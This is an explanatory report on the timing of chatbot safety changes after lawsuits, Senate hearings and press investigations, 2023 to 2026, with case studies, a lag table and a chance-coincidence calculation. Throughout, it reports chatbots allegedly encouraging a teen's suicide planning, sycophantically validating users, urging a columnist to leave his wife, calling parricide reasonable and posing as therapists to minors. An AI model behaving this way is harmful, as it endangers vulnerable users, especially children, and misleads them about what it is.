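# Why chatbot companies change their safeguards after lawsuits, hearings and press coverage

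## What a reactive safety change is

On 26 August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, in a California state court. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide in April. In the complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), they allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, encouraged his suicidal thinking and helped him plan his death. On the day of the suit, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a post about how ChatGPT responds to people in crisis. The post listed existing protections, conceded that they can weaken over a long conversation, and promised parental controls soon. It did not mention the Raines or their suit, as Newsio's *OpenAI says it plans ChatGPT changes after lawsuit* (2025) noted. In a November court filing, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death and had directed him to seek help more than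 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

Chatbot companies have often announced safeguards within days of a lawsuit, a hearing or a press investigation. Whether pressure from these events makes them act depends on what the pressure changed.

A reactive safety change is a safeguard that a company adopts, speeds up or announces because of outside pressure rather than its own risk assessment. A safeguard is any product or policy measure meant to prevent harm, from a filter on replies to a rule about when to call the police. The company's risk assessment consists of its testing, monitoring and research, and warnings from its staff. A pressure event is a dated lawsuit, hearing, official inquiry, bill or press report about harm from the product. The lag is the time between two dated events, such as a lawsuit and an announcement.

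Whether a safety change is reactive depends on the company's reasons for making it, which makes the definition harder to apply than it looks. A filter counts as reactive if a lawsuit led the company to release it in autumn instead of the following spring, but not if it just happened to come out the week after a lawsuit. Some safety work clearly starts before any lawsuit. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, reports that it began testing Claude for sycophancy (the tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests) in 2022, before the first public release. A safeguard introduced in response to a lawsuit can still be excellent.

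### Starting, deciding, announcing and launching

A safeguard reaches users in four steps: staff start work on it, someone with authority decides to ship it, the company announces it, and engineers turn it on. Outside pressure can change the timing of any one step without affecting the others. News coverage tends to treat all four as a single event.

The August post is a good example of an announcement made earlier than planned. OpenAI wrote that it had intended to share more after its next major update but now thought it important to do so sooner, because of "recent heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT in acute crises. Some of the underlying work predated the suit. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published three weeks before it, described tools in development to detect mental distress. That post also announced a small feature that launched the same day, reminders to take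 a break during long sessions.

Parental controls are harder to classify. On 2 September, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had begun building features for families earlier that year. If that is true, the Raine suit cannot have started the work, but it may still have affected the decision to release the controls. On 26 August OpenAI said they were coming "soon", and a week later it promised them within a month. An outsider cannot tell whether the company had just set that deadline or had made an existing one public.

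Companies rarely show how they make these decisions, but OpenAI did in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. Before launch, some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But in an A/B test, which gives different users different versions of a product and compares what they do, the users who tried the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI launched it and later called this the wrong decision. The decision concerned a model rather than a safeguard, but it shows that a company can have a warning for some time before changing what it ships in response.

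A safeguard can also launch before its main announcement. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT with a model that responded better to distress, and it published its full account, including the *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), on 27 October. Dating the safeguard by that account would place it 24 days late.

A company may also announce a change long before launching it. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) examined 43 cases in which people made demands of those who build or use AI systems. One response they identified is "strategic concession and delay", where an institution gives some ground but limits or postpones the correction. In a dispute over Idaho's formula for Medicaid budgets, the plaintiffs won a court-mandated replacement in 2017, but the state had still not fully implemented it when the researchers wrote. They therefore advise campaigners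 to treat implementation as a separate stage. They also acknowledge that their public sources can miss internal measures, a limit that applies to chatbots too. The dates of announcements and launches are usually public, but outsiders tend to learn when work began or when the company decided to ship only if the company tells them or litigation brings out the documents.

### How companies build the safeguards

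How fast a company can act depends on what it has to change. Anthropic describes two ways to correct harmful outputs. Staff can quickly adjust the system prompt of a model already in use, or they can take the slower route of changing the signals that reward the model during training. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation begins. When OpenAI concluded on a Sunday that its April update had made its model behave badly, it edited the prompt that night. Because it still had the previous model, it could begin restoring it on Monday and finish in about 24 hours.

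Training a better model is much slower. According to OpenAI's account of the April episode, engineers first show an existing model ideal answers written by people or other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The candidate model then goes through automated tests, hands-on use by experts, safety evaluations and a small A/B test. For conversations about mental health, the company also has to decide what a good answer would be. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how OpenAI maps the possible harms, measures them, checks its definitions with outside experts, retrains the model and measures again. More than 170 clinicians helped over several months, including by writing ideal responses and rating the model's. They agreed on whether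 a response was desirable only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

A classifier is a small separate model that scans a conversation for a particular kind of content. OpenAI uses classifiers to block replies that break its safety rules, and Anthropic uses one to bring up a banner with crisis helplines. A company can change the score at which a classifier acts without retraining the chatbot. OpenAI wrote on 26 August that it was doing this because its classifiers had sometimes underestimated how severe content was. The main difficulty is that dangerous messages are rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.05 percent of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking or intent, which is 500 in a million. A classifier that caught all 500 but wrongly flagged 1 percent of the other messages would raise about 10,000 false alarms.

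Routing passes a message to a different model. OpenAI already had a router that chose between a fast model and a slower "reasoning" model, which works through a problem before it answers. On 2 September 2025 the company said it would soon send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model. By 28 September it was testing this, and Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had told unsettled users that the switch was temporary and applied one message at a time. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced Turley's statement.

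Age prediction took longer. This software estimates from behaviour whether a user is a minor, so that the company can apply stricter rules. OpenAI announced on 16 September 2025, in *Building towards age prediction* (2025), that it was building the system, and began the rollout four months later, on 20 January 2026. According to *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model uses the age of the account, the times when the person is usually active, changes in usage over time and the age the person has given. A teenager mistaken for an adult gets the adult product, while an adult mistaken for a minor loses some functions until they confirm their age, for instance with a selfie. OpenAI chose to apply the teenage settings when in doubt. Since August 2026 the estimate has also determined who gets a separate version of the product, which the company described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*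 (2026).

Account controls are closer to ordinary software. A parent can link their account to a teenager's, turn off memory or chat history, and set hours when the teenager cannot use the chatbot. Alerts to a parent about acute distress are harder to get right because they depend on the same imperfect detection as other safeguards.

Human review needs staff and a settled policy on whom to tell. In August 2025, when OpenAI detected users planning to harm others, it sent their conversations to a small trained team that could ban accounts or refer imminent threats to the police. The company did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy, but it raised the idea of letting users name someone for ChatGPT to contact in a severe case. That feature combines automated detection with trained reviewers. It began to reach adult users on 7 May 2026, when OpenAI published *Introducing Trusted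 Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), more than eight months after the company first raised the idea.

These differences affect how to interpret a short lag. A newly trained model released a week after a lawsuit was almost certainly in preparation before it, but work on a new instruction or a lower threshold may have started afterward. Pi and colleagues likewise found that institutions adjust relatively quickly when they have an alternative ready to implement. They give the example of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, introducing age verification.

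### Where the pressure comes from

The Raine case is a private injury suit in which the parents' claims include defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. They asked for damages and an injunction, a court order that would require OpenAI to verify ages, provide parental controls, end conversations automatically when self-harm methods come up, and submit to quarterly audits by an independent monitor. OpenAI's post that day included the parental controls but no outside audit. Meetali Jain, one of the family's lawyers, told CBS News that the company's statement was promising but that an independent party needed to hold it to the changes (*OpenAI says changes will be made to ChatGPT*, 2025).

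State attorneys general can sue under consumer protection law, where cases are largely about what a company told the public. The Florida Attorney General's Office announced the first state suit against OpenAI on 1 June 2026, in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. The state wants damages. According to the privacy group EPIC, it also wants the court to stop OpenAI from presenting ChatGPT as safe and from collecting minors' data without notice and parental consent. Eight more states sued on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, say the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, and they count five new private suits in the same two days.

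A regulator can put pressure on companies without accusing them of wrongdoing. In September 2025 the FTC, the US consumer protection and competition agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from users' engagement (FTC, 2025). The seven included Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI's parent company. The FTC used its power to conduct studies without a specific law enforcement purpose, so the companies had to answer its questions but did not have to change their products.

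Legislators can press companies through hearings and bills. On 16 September 2025, Matthew Raine and two other parents testified at *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), a hearing held by a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee. Senator Josh Hawley, the chair, said he had invited company representatives and none came. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, also recorded Senator Dick Durbin arguing for the AI LEAD Act, a bill to let people sue AI companies in federal court for harm their systems cause. Durbin, a former trial lawyer, thought that giving victims a day in court would quickly get the companies' attention. A bill can influence companies before it passes, since a company may prefer to design its own safeguard while it still can.

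Journalists contribute both by uncovering harm and by asking for comment. Earlier in August 2025, the writer Laura Reiley published an essay in the *New York Times* about her daughter's suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. After the Senate hearing, NPR (2025) questioned OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, and all three replied that they were redesigning their chatbots to be safer.

These pressures overlap, so attributing a safeguard to a single event is often guesswork. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that on the day of the hearing, OpenAI announced its age prediction plans and another family sued Character.AI.

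### Three explanations for the same dates

When a company adds a safeguard soon after a lawsuit, the lawsuit may have caused the change, meaning that without it the company would have built the safeguard later or not at all. The lawsuit may instead have changed only when the company announced a safeguard that would have reached users on the same date anyway. Or the same harm may have prompted both, as when a death leads the family to sue and separately leads the company's staff to work on a fix.

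These explanations have different practical consequences. If lawsuits cause companies to add safeguards, making it easier to sue should produce more safeguards, as Hawley and Durbin argued. If lawsuits mostly make companies announce changes sooner, users get earlier information but little extra protection. If companies respond to the harm itself, how soon they learn of it matters most.

The events of August 2025 partly support each explanation. OpenAI's remark about sharing its plans sooner suggests that it brought its announcement forward. It cited recent cases of people in crisis, which is compatible with a response to the deaths themselves, although "cases" could also include lawsuits. However, OpenAI mentioned parental controls and trusted contacts in its post of 26 August but not in its post of 4 August, which could mean that the suit produced them. OpenAI later said that work on family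 features began earlier in the year, which weakens that inference, but it said so a week after the Raines sued, when it had an obvious interest in showing that it had not waited.

Internal schedules would be better evidence. If the suit caused a safeguard, plans from before 26 August should omit it or give it a later date. If the suit changed only the timing of the announcement, the planned and actual launch dates should match. If the harm prompted the work, the work should have begun soon after the company learned of the harm, whether or not anyone had sued. Even an early start would not rule out outside pressure, because a Florida mother had sued Character.AI in 2024 over her son's suicide, and OpenAI's staff could have read about that case.

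## When chatbot companies changed their safeguards, and what came just before

The table below pairs the main safety changes from 2023 to 2026 with a pressure event close to each one. It uses public dates because internal company schedules are mostly unavailable. The dates come from company posts, court filings and Senate records where these exist, and otherwise from the press. Where the lag column gives two figures, both count from the pressure event, the first to the announcement and the second to the launch.

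| Company | Pressure event | Announcement | Launch | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luka (Replika) | Italian privacy order, 2 Feb 2023 | None beforehand | End of erotic role play, Feb 2023 | Days |
| Microsoft (Bing) | *New York Times* column, 16 Feb 2023 | Limits on chat length, 17 Feb 2023 | 17 Feb 2023 | 1 day |
| Character.AI | Garcia suit, 22 Oct 2024 | New protections for minors, 22 Oct 2024 | In stages | Same day |
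| Character.AI | Texas suit, 9 Dec 2024 | Separate model for teenagers, 12 Dec 2024 | Dec 2024 | 3 days |
| Character.AI | Texas suit, 9 Dec 2024 | Parental controls, 12 Dec 2024 | Late Mar 2025 | 3 days; about 15 weeks |
| Character.AI | Senate bill, 28 Oct 2025 | End of open-ended chat for minors, 29 Oct 2025 | 25 Nov 2025 | 1 day; 28 days |
| Meta | Questions from Reuters, Aug 2025 | Confirmed 14 Aug 2025 | Deletion of chat rules, before 14 Aug 2025 | Under 2 weeks |
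| Meta | Reuters report, 14 Aug 2025 | Interim limits on teenagers' chats, 29 Aug 2025 | In stages | 15 days |
| Meta | Reuters report, 14 Aug 2025 | Parental controls, 17 Oct 2025 | Promised for early 2026 | 64 days to announcement |
| Meta | New Mexico trial, Feb 2026 | Pause on teenagers' access to AI characters, 23 Jan 2026 | Promised for the following weeks | Days before the trial |
| OpenAI | Raine suit, 26 Aug 2025 | Parental controls, 26 Aug 2025 | 29 Sep 2025 | Same day; 34 days |
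| OpenAI | Raine suit, 26 Aug 2025 | Model update for users in distress, 26 Aug 2025 | 3 Oct 2025 | Same day; 38 days |
| OpenAI | Raine suit, 26 Aug 2025 | Trusted contact, as an idea, 26 Aug 2025 | 7 May 2026 | Same day; 254 days |
| OpenAI | Senate hearing, 16 Sep 2025 | Age prediction, 16 Sep 2025 | 20 Jan 2026 | Hours before the hearing; 126 days |
| OpenAI | Florida suit, 1 Jun 2026 | ChatGPT for Teens, 18 Aug 2026 | 18 Aug 2026 | 78 days |
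| OpenAI | Suits by eight states, 14 Oct 2026 | No new safeguard in its reply | None | None |
| xAI | Outcry over Grok deepfakes, from late Dec 2025 | Limits on image tools, 9 Jan 2026 | 9 Jan 2026 | About 2 weeks |

Companies look quick to respond when the delay is measured from the most recent event before a change. Character.AI announced the end of open-ended chat for minors one day after senators introduced a bill to ban it, but 372 days after a mother first sued the company over her son's death.

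### OpenAI after the Raine suit

On the day of the Raine suit, OpenAI mentioned three projects: parental controls, a trusted contact feature and a model update to help ground users who were losing touch with reality. Users got the parental controls after 34 days, the model update after 38 and the trusted contact feature after 254. The lag to announcement was zero days for all three, so it is a poor guide to when a safeguard will reach users.

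A week later OpenAI published a plan for the next 120 days, ending on 31 December. It wrote that "this work has already been underway" and that it was previewing its plans so people would not have to wait for launches to see where it was heading. It aimed to launch as many of the improvements as possible that year but did not promise to launch them all. By 3 October it had begun testing the new routing and had launched the parental controls and the model update. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), published on 18 December, added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to the document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. The trusted contact feature launched more than four months after the 120 days ended.

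Adam's father thought the plan far too slow. In *Written Testimony*, Raine (2025) compared the plan's 120 days with the one week that, according to press reports, OpenAI had spent testing GPT-4o, the model Adam used. The comparison does not show that OpenAI was stalling, since some of the work depended on clinicians writing and rating replies. But if the press reports are right, the company was more willing to hurry the launch than the fixes.

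The evidence that work began before the suit is strongest for the model update. OpenAI pointed out that the system card for GPT-5, a technical document it published before the suit, when it released the model in early August, had already mentioned efforts to improve safety around mental and emotional distress. For parental controls, the only evidence of an earlier start is the company's word.

Of these changes, OpenAI's policy on contacting the police is the hardest to see as already planned when the Raines sued, because on that day the company was publicly explaining why it did not refer self-harm cases to the police. Three weeks later, it announced the opposite policy for minors. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025) that if a user under 18 was having suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the parents and, if it could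 not reach them and harm was imminent, the authorities. He explained that privacy, freedom and teenagers' safety were in conflict, and that for teenagers safety would come first. He said that OpenAI had talked with experts before deciding. At the end of September, the company was still working out when and how its staff should contact emergency services.

Altman's essay and OpenAI's announcement of age prediction both appeared on 16 September, the day of the Senate hearing on chatbots. The announcement came out in the morning, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI announces special ChatGPT for teenagers ahead of Senate hearing*. The Senate Judiciary Committee recorded that the hearing opened at 2:47 in the afternoon, so the parents' testimony cannot have prompted the announcement. But the subcommittee had given notice of the hearing, so OpenAI could have prepared for it, and California's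 attorney general had opened an investigation of the company earlier that month. OpenAI mentioned neither the hearing nor the investigation, and wrote that it had expanded its conversations with experts, advocacy groups and policymakers over the previous two weeks. It also added one control to those it had promised on 2 September, an option for parents to set hours when a teenager could not use ChatGPT.

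OpenAI released parental controls on 29 September, 27 days after promising them within a month. *Introducing parental controls* (2025) described several features that were not in the original promise, including switches for voice mode and image generation and a way to keep a teenager's conversations out of model training. If the system detects a possible risk of self-harm, a small team reviews the case and contacts the parents by email, text message and phone alert. The next day OpenAI released Sora, its video app, with parental controls already in place rather than adding them after a lawsuit.

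News reports tied the controls to the Raine case. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Launches Parental Controls for ChatGPT After Teen’s Death* (2025) described mounting pressure on the company, and The Star's *What we know about ChatGPT’s new parental controls* (2025) noted that they came after the suit. OpenAI's own post mentioned no lawsuit but said that the attorneys general of California and Delaware had helped inform its approach. So officials who could investigate the company had some influence on the design, whether or not the lawsuit prompted the work.

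OpenAI did not roll out age prediction until 20 January 2026, and users in the European Union had to wait a few weeks longer. The company also had a commercial motive for the system. Profit's *OpenAI introduces global age prediction feature on ChatGPT to identify minor accounts* (2026), a republished Reuters report, noted that the rollout came as OpenAI prepared to allow adult content on ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote that separating the age groups would let it "treat adults like adults". A company that wants to sell a less restricted product to adults needs to keep minors out of it, even if nobody has sued. The Senate hearing may explain the timing of OpenAI's announcement, but the plans for adult content gave the company a reason to build the system anyway.

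The trusted contact feature is OpenAI's slowest safeguard in the table. Six months after raising the idea, the company wrote in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that the feature would arrive soon. The same post, dated 27 February, reported that a California court had just combined a number of mental health cases against OpenAI into a single proceeding, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers had told the court they intended to file more. OpenAI introduced this news with the word "separately" and wrote that it would keep improving its technology "independent of any litigation". Covering both subjects in one post makes the separation less convincing, although a general update on mental health would naturally include both.

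The finished feature is more complex than a saved phone number, which may explain some of the delay. As OpenAI described it in May, the user names one adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. Trained reviewers then decide whether to send the contact a brief message, which includes none of the conversation. The company tries to finish that review within an hour. In August 2025 OpenAI had also been exploring a version for teenagers, but it launched the feature for adults and relied on alerts to parents for teenagers.

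It is difficult to say which event to pair with the release of ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026) listed several candidates. Families of victims of a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, had sued in April, and Florida had sued in June. In the week before the launch, a Massachusetts prosecutor had charged a 17-year-old with murdering two relatives after conversations with ChatGPT about the idea. A week is too short to build a separate version of the product, so the murder charge could explain only the launch date. The launch also came just before the American school year, and one new feature lets families set "Study Hours" during which ChatGPT acts as a tutor.

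Much of the product consisted of protections OpenAI had introduced over the previous year. The new parts included a reminder to take a break after 90 minutes of use within three hours, a warning before a teenager uploads a sensitive image, and stronger limits on ChatGPT expressing personal feelings towards the user. The company said it would add alerts to parents about eating disorders within weeks.

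### Character.AI from the Garcia suit to the end of open-ended chat

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's parent company, its two founders and Google in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February. She told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the service's chatbots had presented themselves to him as romantic partners and licensed psychotherapists, and that the platform had no way to alert an adult when he confided suicidal thoughts. The defendants invoked the First Amendment's protection of free speech, an argument the court had so far rejected when she testified.

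On the day it was sued, Character.AI introduced changes meant to keep minors out of sexual dialogue, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. The company's blog post about the changes did not mention the case, but the company plainly meant the public to connect the two. TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* reported that the company linked to the blog post in the same message on the social network X that offered condolences to the family.

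Like OpenAI a year later, Character.AI said that the work had begun earlier. *Character.AI Enhances Safety Measures with New Features for User Protection* (Anderson, 2024) repeats the company's statement that it had invested significantly in trust and safety over the previous six months. That would put the start in April 2024, after Sewell's death but before the suit. The statement does not show when the company learned of the death, or whether the October features were part of that investment.

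Less than a month later, Character.AI published a second set of safety plans, this time under pressure from journalists who had found chatbots on the service with themes of suicide and child sexual abuse. Harrison Dupré remarked in *Character.AI Promises Changes After Revelations of Pedophile and Suicide Bots* that the company was promising big changes "again".

Two Texas families sued Character.AI on Monday, 9 December, according to The News' *Character.AI introduces safety measures amid teen suicide lawsuits*. They alleged that the service had exposed an 11-year-old to sexual content, and that a chatbot had told a 17-year-old that killing his parents would be a reasonable response to limits on his screen time. Three days later, the company announced a separate model for teenagers. CBS News' *AI company says its chatbots will change interactions with teen users* reported that this model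 was more conservative than the adult one, especially about romance. The company also said it would show a crisis line to users who mentioned suicide or self-harm and notify people who had spent an hour on the platform.

The company said that it had built the teenage model in the past month, according to Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024). On that account, the work began in about mid-November, well before the Texas families sued but after Garcia had. Because of the Garcia suit and the November press coverage, the fact that work began before the Texas suit is only weak evidence that the company planned the model independently of litigation.

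The company also promised parental controls for the first quarter of 2025 and met that deadline in late March, when it announced a weekly email telling parents how long their teenager had spent on the service and which characters they had talked to most. A week later, according to a news article on Senator Welch's office website, senators demanded safety information from chatbot companies. A table that listed their demand as the only source of pressure would therefore show the safeguard coming first.

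Character.AI was fighting the families in court while it was making some of the changes their lawsuits called for. The mother who brought one of the Texas claims testified as Jane Doe at the Senate hearing. She said the company had forced her case into arbitration, a private alternative to court, by arguing that her son had accepted a contract at 15 that capped the company's liability at $100. Garcia testified that the company had called her son's last messages confidential trade secrets and that she had not been allowed to read them.

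Pressure on Character.AI grew quickly in the autumn of 2025. The FTC began its inquiry in September, and on 16 September another family sued over the death of a 13-year-old. Two days later Senator Hawley requested documents from Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025). In October the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found a chatbot modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that kept flirting with a reporter who had claimed to be a child. Character.AI took down several of the chatbots the journalists flagged. California also enacted a law requiring chatbots to identify themselves as AI and to tell minors to take breaks. On 28 October Hawley and four other senators introduced the GUARD Act, a bill that would ban AI companions for minors, according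 to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025).

The next day Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then it would limit them to two hours a day and lower that limit in stages. It would also introduce a new age-checking system and fund an AI safety laboratory. The company had almost certainly prepared some of this earlier. The idea of a ban had been public for at least six weeks. At the September hearing, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families on technology, had asked Congress to require age checks and limit minors' access to AI companions.

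Character.AI was unusually open about outside influence. In a statement reproduced in SiliconANGLE's *After a death and lawsuits, Character.AI will ban teens from speaking* (2025), the company cited "recent news reports raising questions" and questions from regulators about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". It said it had weighed these, along with feedback from safety experts and parents, before making its decision. It did not mention the lawsuits. The phrase about content controls amounts to an argument that better filters, which the company had spent a year building, could not resolve these concerns.

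Character.ai's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, told BBC News in *Character.ai to ban teens from talking to its AI chatbots* that the announcement was a continuation of the company's belief that it should build the safest entertainment platform of its kind. Andy Burrows, head of the Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide prevention charity, said that it had taken sustained pressure from the media and politicians to make the company act, and that it seemed to be acting before regulators forced it to. The company's written statement is closer to Burrows's explanation than to Anand's.

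Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for under-18s would affect about a tenth of its 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE. Meetali Jain, who represents several of the families, called the ban a good first step in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025). But she said the company had not explained how it would verify ages or considered what suddenly losing the chatbots might do to teenagers who depended on them. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported similar doubts among experts about the age checks. The ban took effect on schedule, and Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, now tells parents that under-18s have been unable to hold open-ended conversations on the service since 25 November.

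About six weeks after that date, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle with Garcia and with families in Texas, Colorado and New York. The court filings contained no admission of liability and disclosed no terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether the families obtained any safety commitments beyond the changes Character.AI had already made. Nolan (2026) observed in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that those changes might also protect the company from further legal action.

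### Meta before and after the Reuters report

Meta made its fastest change before the public knew about the problem. In August 2025, Reuters obtained internal guidelines that allowed Meta's chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta deleted the passages after Reuters sent it questions and before the report came out on 14 August. The company confirmed that the document was genuine, but a spokesperson told Nolan that the examples Reuters had quoted were inaccurate and that Meta had since removed them. Deleting the passages required a decision but no engineering, and a journalist's questions were enough to prompt it.

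Meta took longer to change how its chatbots behaved. On 29 August, 15 days after the report, it said it was training them not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers and not to have romantic conversations with them. It called these measures temporary. On 17 October it announced parental controls for its AI characters, which are chatbots with distinct personalities on Facebook, Instagram and the Meta AI app. According to Nolan, parents would be able to block all the characters or particular ones and see summaries of the topics their teenager discussed. The controls were due early in 2026 in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia.

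Before they did, Meta went further and said on 23 January 2026 that it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters altogether in the coming weeks. It described the pause as temporary, until it finished a new version with built-in parental controls. The announcement came days before a trial in New Mexico, where the state had accused Meta of failing to protect children on its platforms and had obtained internal messages about the chatbots. Like OpenAI's announcement on the morning of the Senate hearing, Meta's came too early to be a reaction to anything said in the proceedings. But a trial date is public months ahead, and a company about to face a jury has good reason to remove a product that its opponents could use against it. Meta also had a practical reason, since it would have been odd to keep offering teenagers a version it was already replacing.

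### xAI, and two cases from 2023

Elon Musk's company xAI changed its chatbot Grok because people were using its image tools to make sexual deepfakes. From late December 2025, users of Musk's social network X had Grok sexualise photographs of women and children. Nolan reported on 9 January 2026 that Musk had restricted the tools after this wave. At first xAI only limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could misuse the tool without changing what it could do. Pressure grew when Britain's communications regulator opened a formal investigation on 12 January. On 14 January X said it would stop all users, paying or not, from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. California's attorney general announced an investigation the same day.

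The pattern began before the lawsuits over teenagers. In February 2023 Microsoft was testing a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. On 16 February the *New York Times* published a column by Kevin Roose about a long conversation in which the chatbot declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. The next day Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per conversation and 50 per day, explaining that very long sessions could confuse the model. Microsoft had learned this from its public testing as well as from the press, so the column was not the only reason for the change. The company could act quickly because a simple cap needed no new training. It began to loosen the limits four days later.

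Replika is a companion chatbot from the company Luka, and some of its users had romantic and sexual conversations with it. On 2 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to minors and the lack of effective age checks. Within days, users in Italy and elsewhere found that their chatbots refused erotic role play, a change that went well beyond what the authority had demanded. In late March, Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before 1 February, after many had protested that the company had altered a companion they loved.

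### Demands that companies did not meet

A list of safeguards leaves out the requests that companies turned down or ignored. At the Senate hearing, Matthew Raine's one request of OpenAI was that it guarantee ChatGPT was safe or withdraw GPT-4o from the market at once. OpenAI did not withdraw it that month. Twelve days after the hearing, Nick Turley reassured unsettled users about routing, and Willison recorded that they were still using GPT-4o.

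The Raines had also asked for independent audits. OpenAI brought in outsiders, including a council of experts on well-being and a network of physicians. But it said in its 120-day plan that the council would advise and that the company "remains accountable for the choices we make". Advisers appointed by the company have no power to report to a court that it has broken its commitments.

In Texas, the families asked a judge to shut Character.AI down until it fixed the dangers they alleged. The company kept operating and took almost a year to stop offering minors the kind of conversation at issue, which it did without a court order. That is the longest delay in the record between a specific demand from plaintiffs and a change that largely met it.

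Meta is the clearest case of a company that responded little to a warning. Torney told the Senate hearing that Common Sense Media and Stanford Medicine had tested Meta's chatbot with accounts registered to 14-year-olds. When the testers' messages contained obvious references to suicide, only about one conversation in five led to appropriate help. He said his organisation shared its findings with Meta but heard only from the crisis communications team, and not from trust and safety. He also said the chatbot was still giving his researchers dangerous content the night before the hearing, more than two weeks after Meta had announced its new training. Torney represents an advocacy group that wants stricter laws, and the Senate record contains no answer from Meta, which had declined to attend. Still, the previous night's test is direct evidence that the announced change had not yet fixed the problem.

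By 2026, OpenAI was answering new lawsuits by pointing to safeguards it had already introduced. After the Tumbler Ridge families sued in April, it said it had already strengthened its protections. When Florida sued in June, accusing it among other things of addicting minors to a tool with "no parental oversight", OpenAI replied that its protections led the industry. By then it had offered parental controls for eight months, though they work only if a parent and a teenager agree to link their accounts.

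In the largest legal action so far, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts on 14 October 2026. According to *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (Stanciuc, 2026), they claim that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion, and that once ChatGPT had won users' trust, it reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached some people to harm themselves or others. They want penalties, damages and court orders that would change how ChatGPT works. They also want to stop OpenAI from developing AI that can improve itself unless the company meets safety conditions. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT has age-specific protections that many other AI products lack, and announced no new safeguard in that statement. It had introduced most of those protections after the Raine suit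 and was now citing them in its defence.

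## What the timing can and cannot prove

Many safeguard announcements came close enough in time to lawsuits, hearings or press coverage to suggest a connection, but with enough announcements and events, some would fall close together by chance.

### How often chance would produce a match

Suppose a company faces 12 pressure events in a year and makes eight safety announcements. An announcement counts as a match if it comes the day before an event, the same day or the day after. If these three-day windows never overlap, they cover 36 of 365 days, or about 10 percent of the year. If the company picked its dates at random, each announcement would have about a 10 percent chance of matching, and the company would average about 0.8 matches out of eight.

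The binomial formula gives the probability of each number of matches. It multiplies the number of ways to choose which announcements match by the probability of any one such combination.

| Matches | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9^8 | 43.05% |
| 1 | 8 × 0.1 × 0.9^7 | 38.26% |
| 2 | 28 × 0.1^2 × 0.9^6 | 14.88% |
| 3 | 56 × 0.1^3 × 0.9^5 | 3.31% |

These add up to 99.5 percent, leaving a 0.5 percent (1 in 200) chance of four or more matches. This apparently good evidence against coincidence depends on how many events the analyst counts and how wide the windows are.

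| Events in the year | Window | Share of days covered | Chance of 4 or more matches in 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 days | 10% | 0.5% |
| 24 | 3 days | 20% | 5.6% |
| 12 | 7 days | 23% | 8.8% |
| 24 | 7 days | 46% | 55% |
| 12 | 30 days | 99% | Almost 100% |

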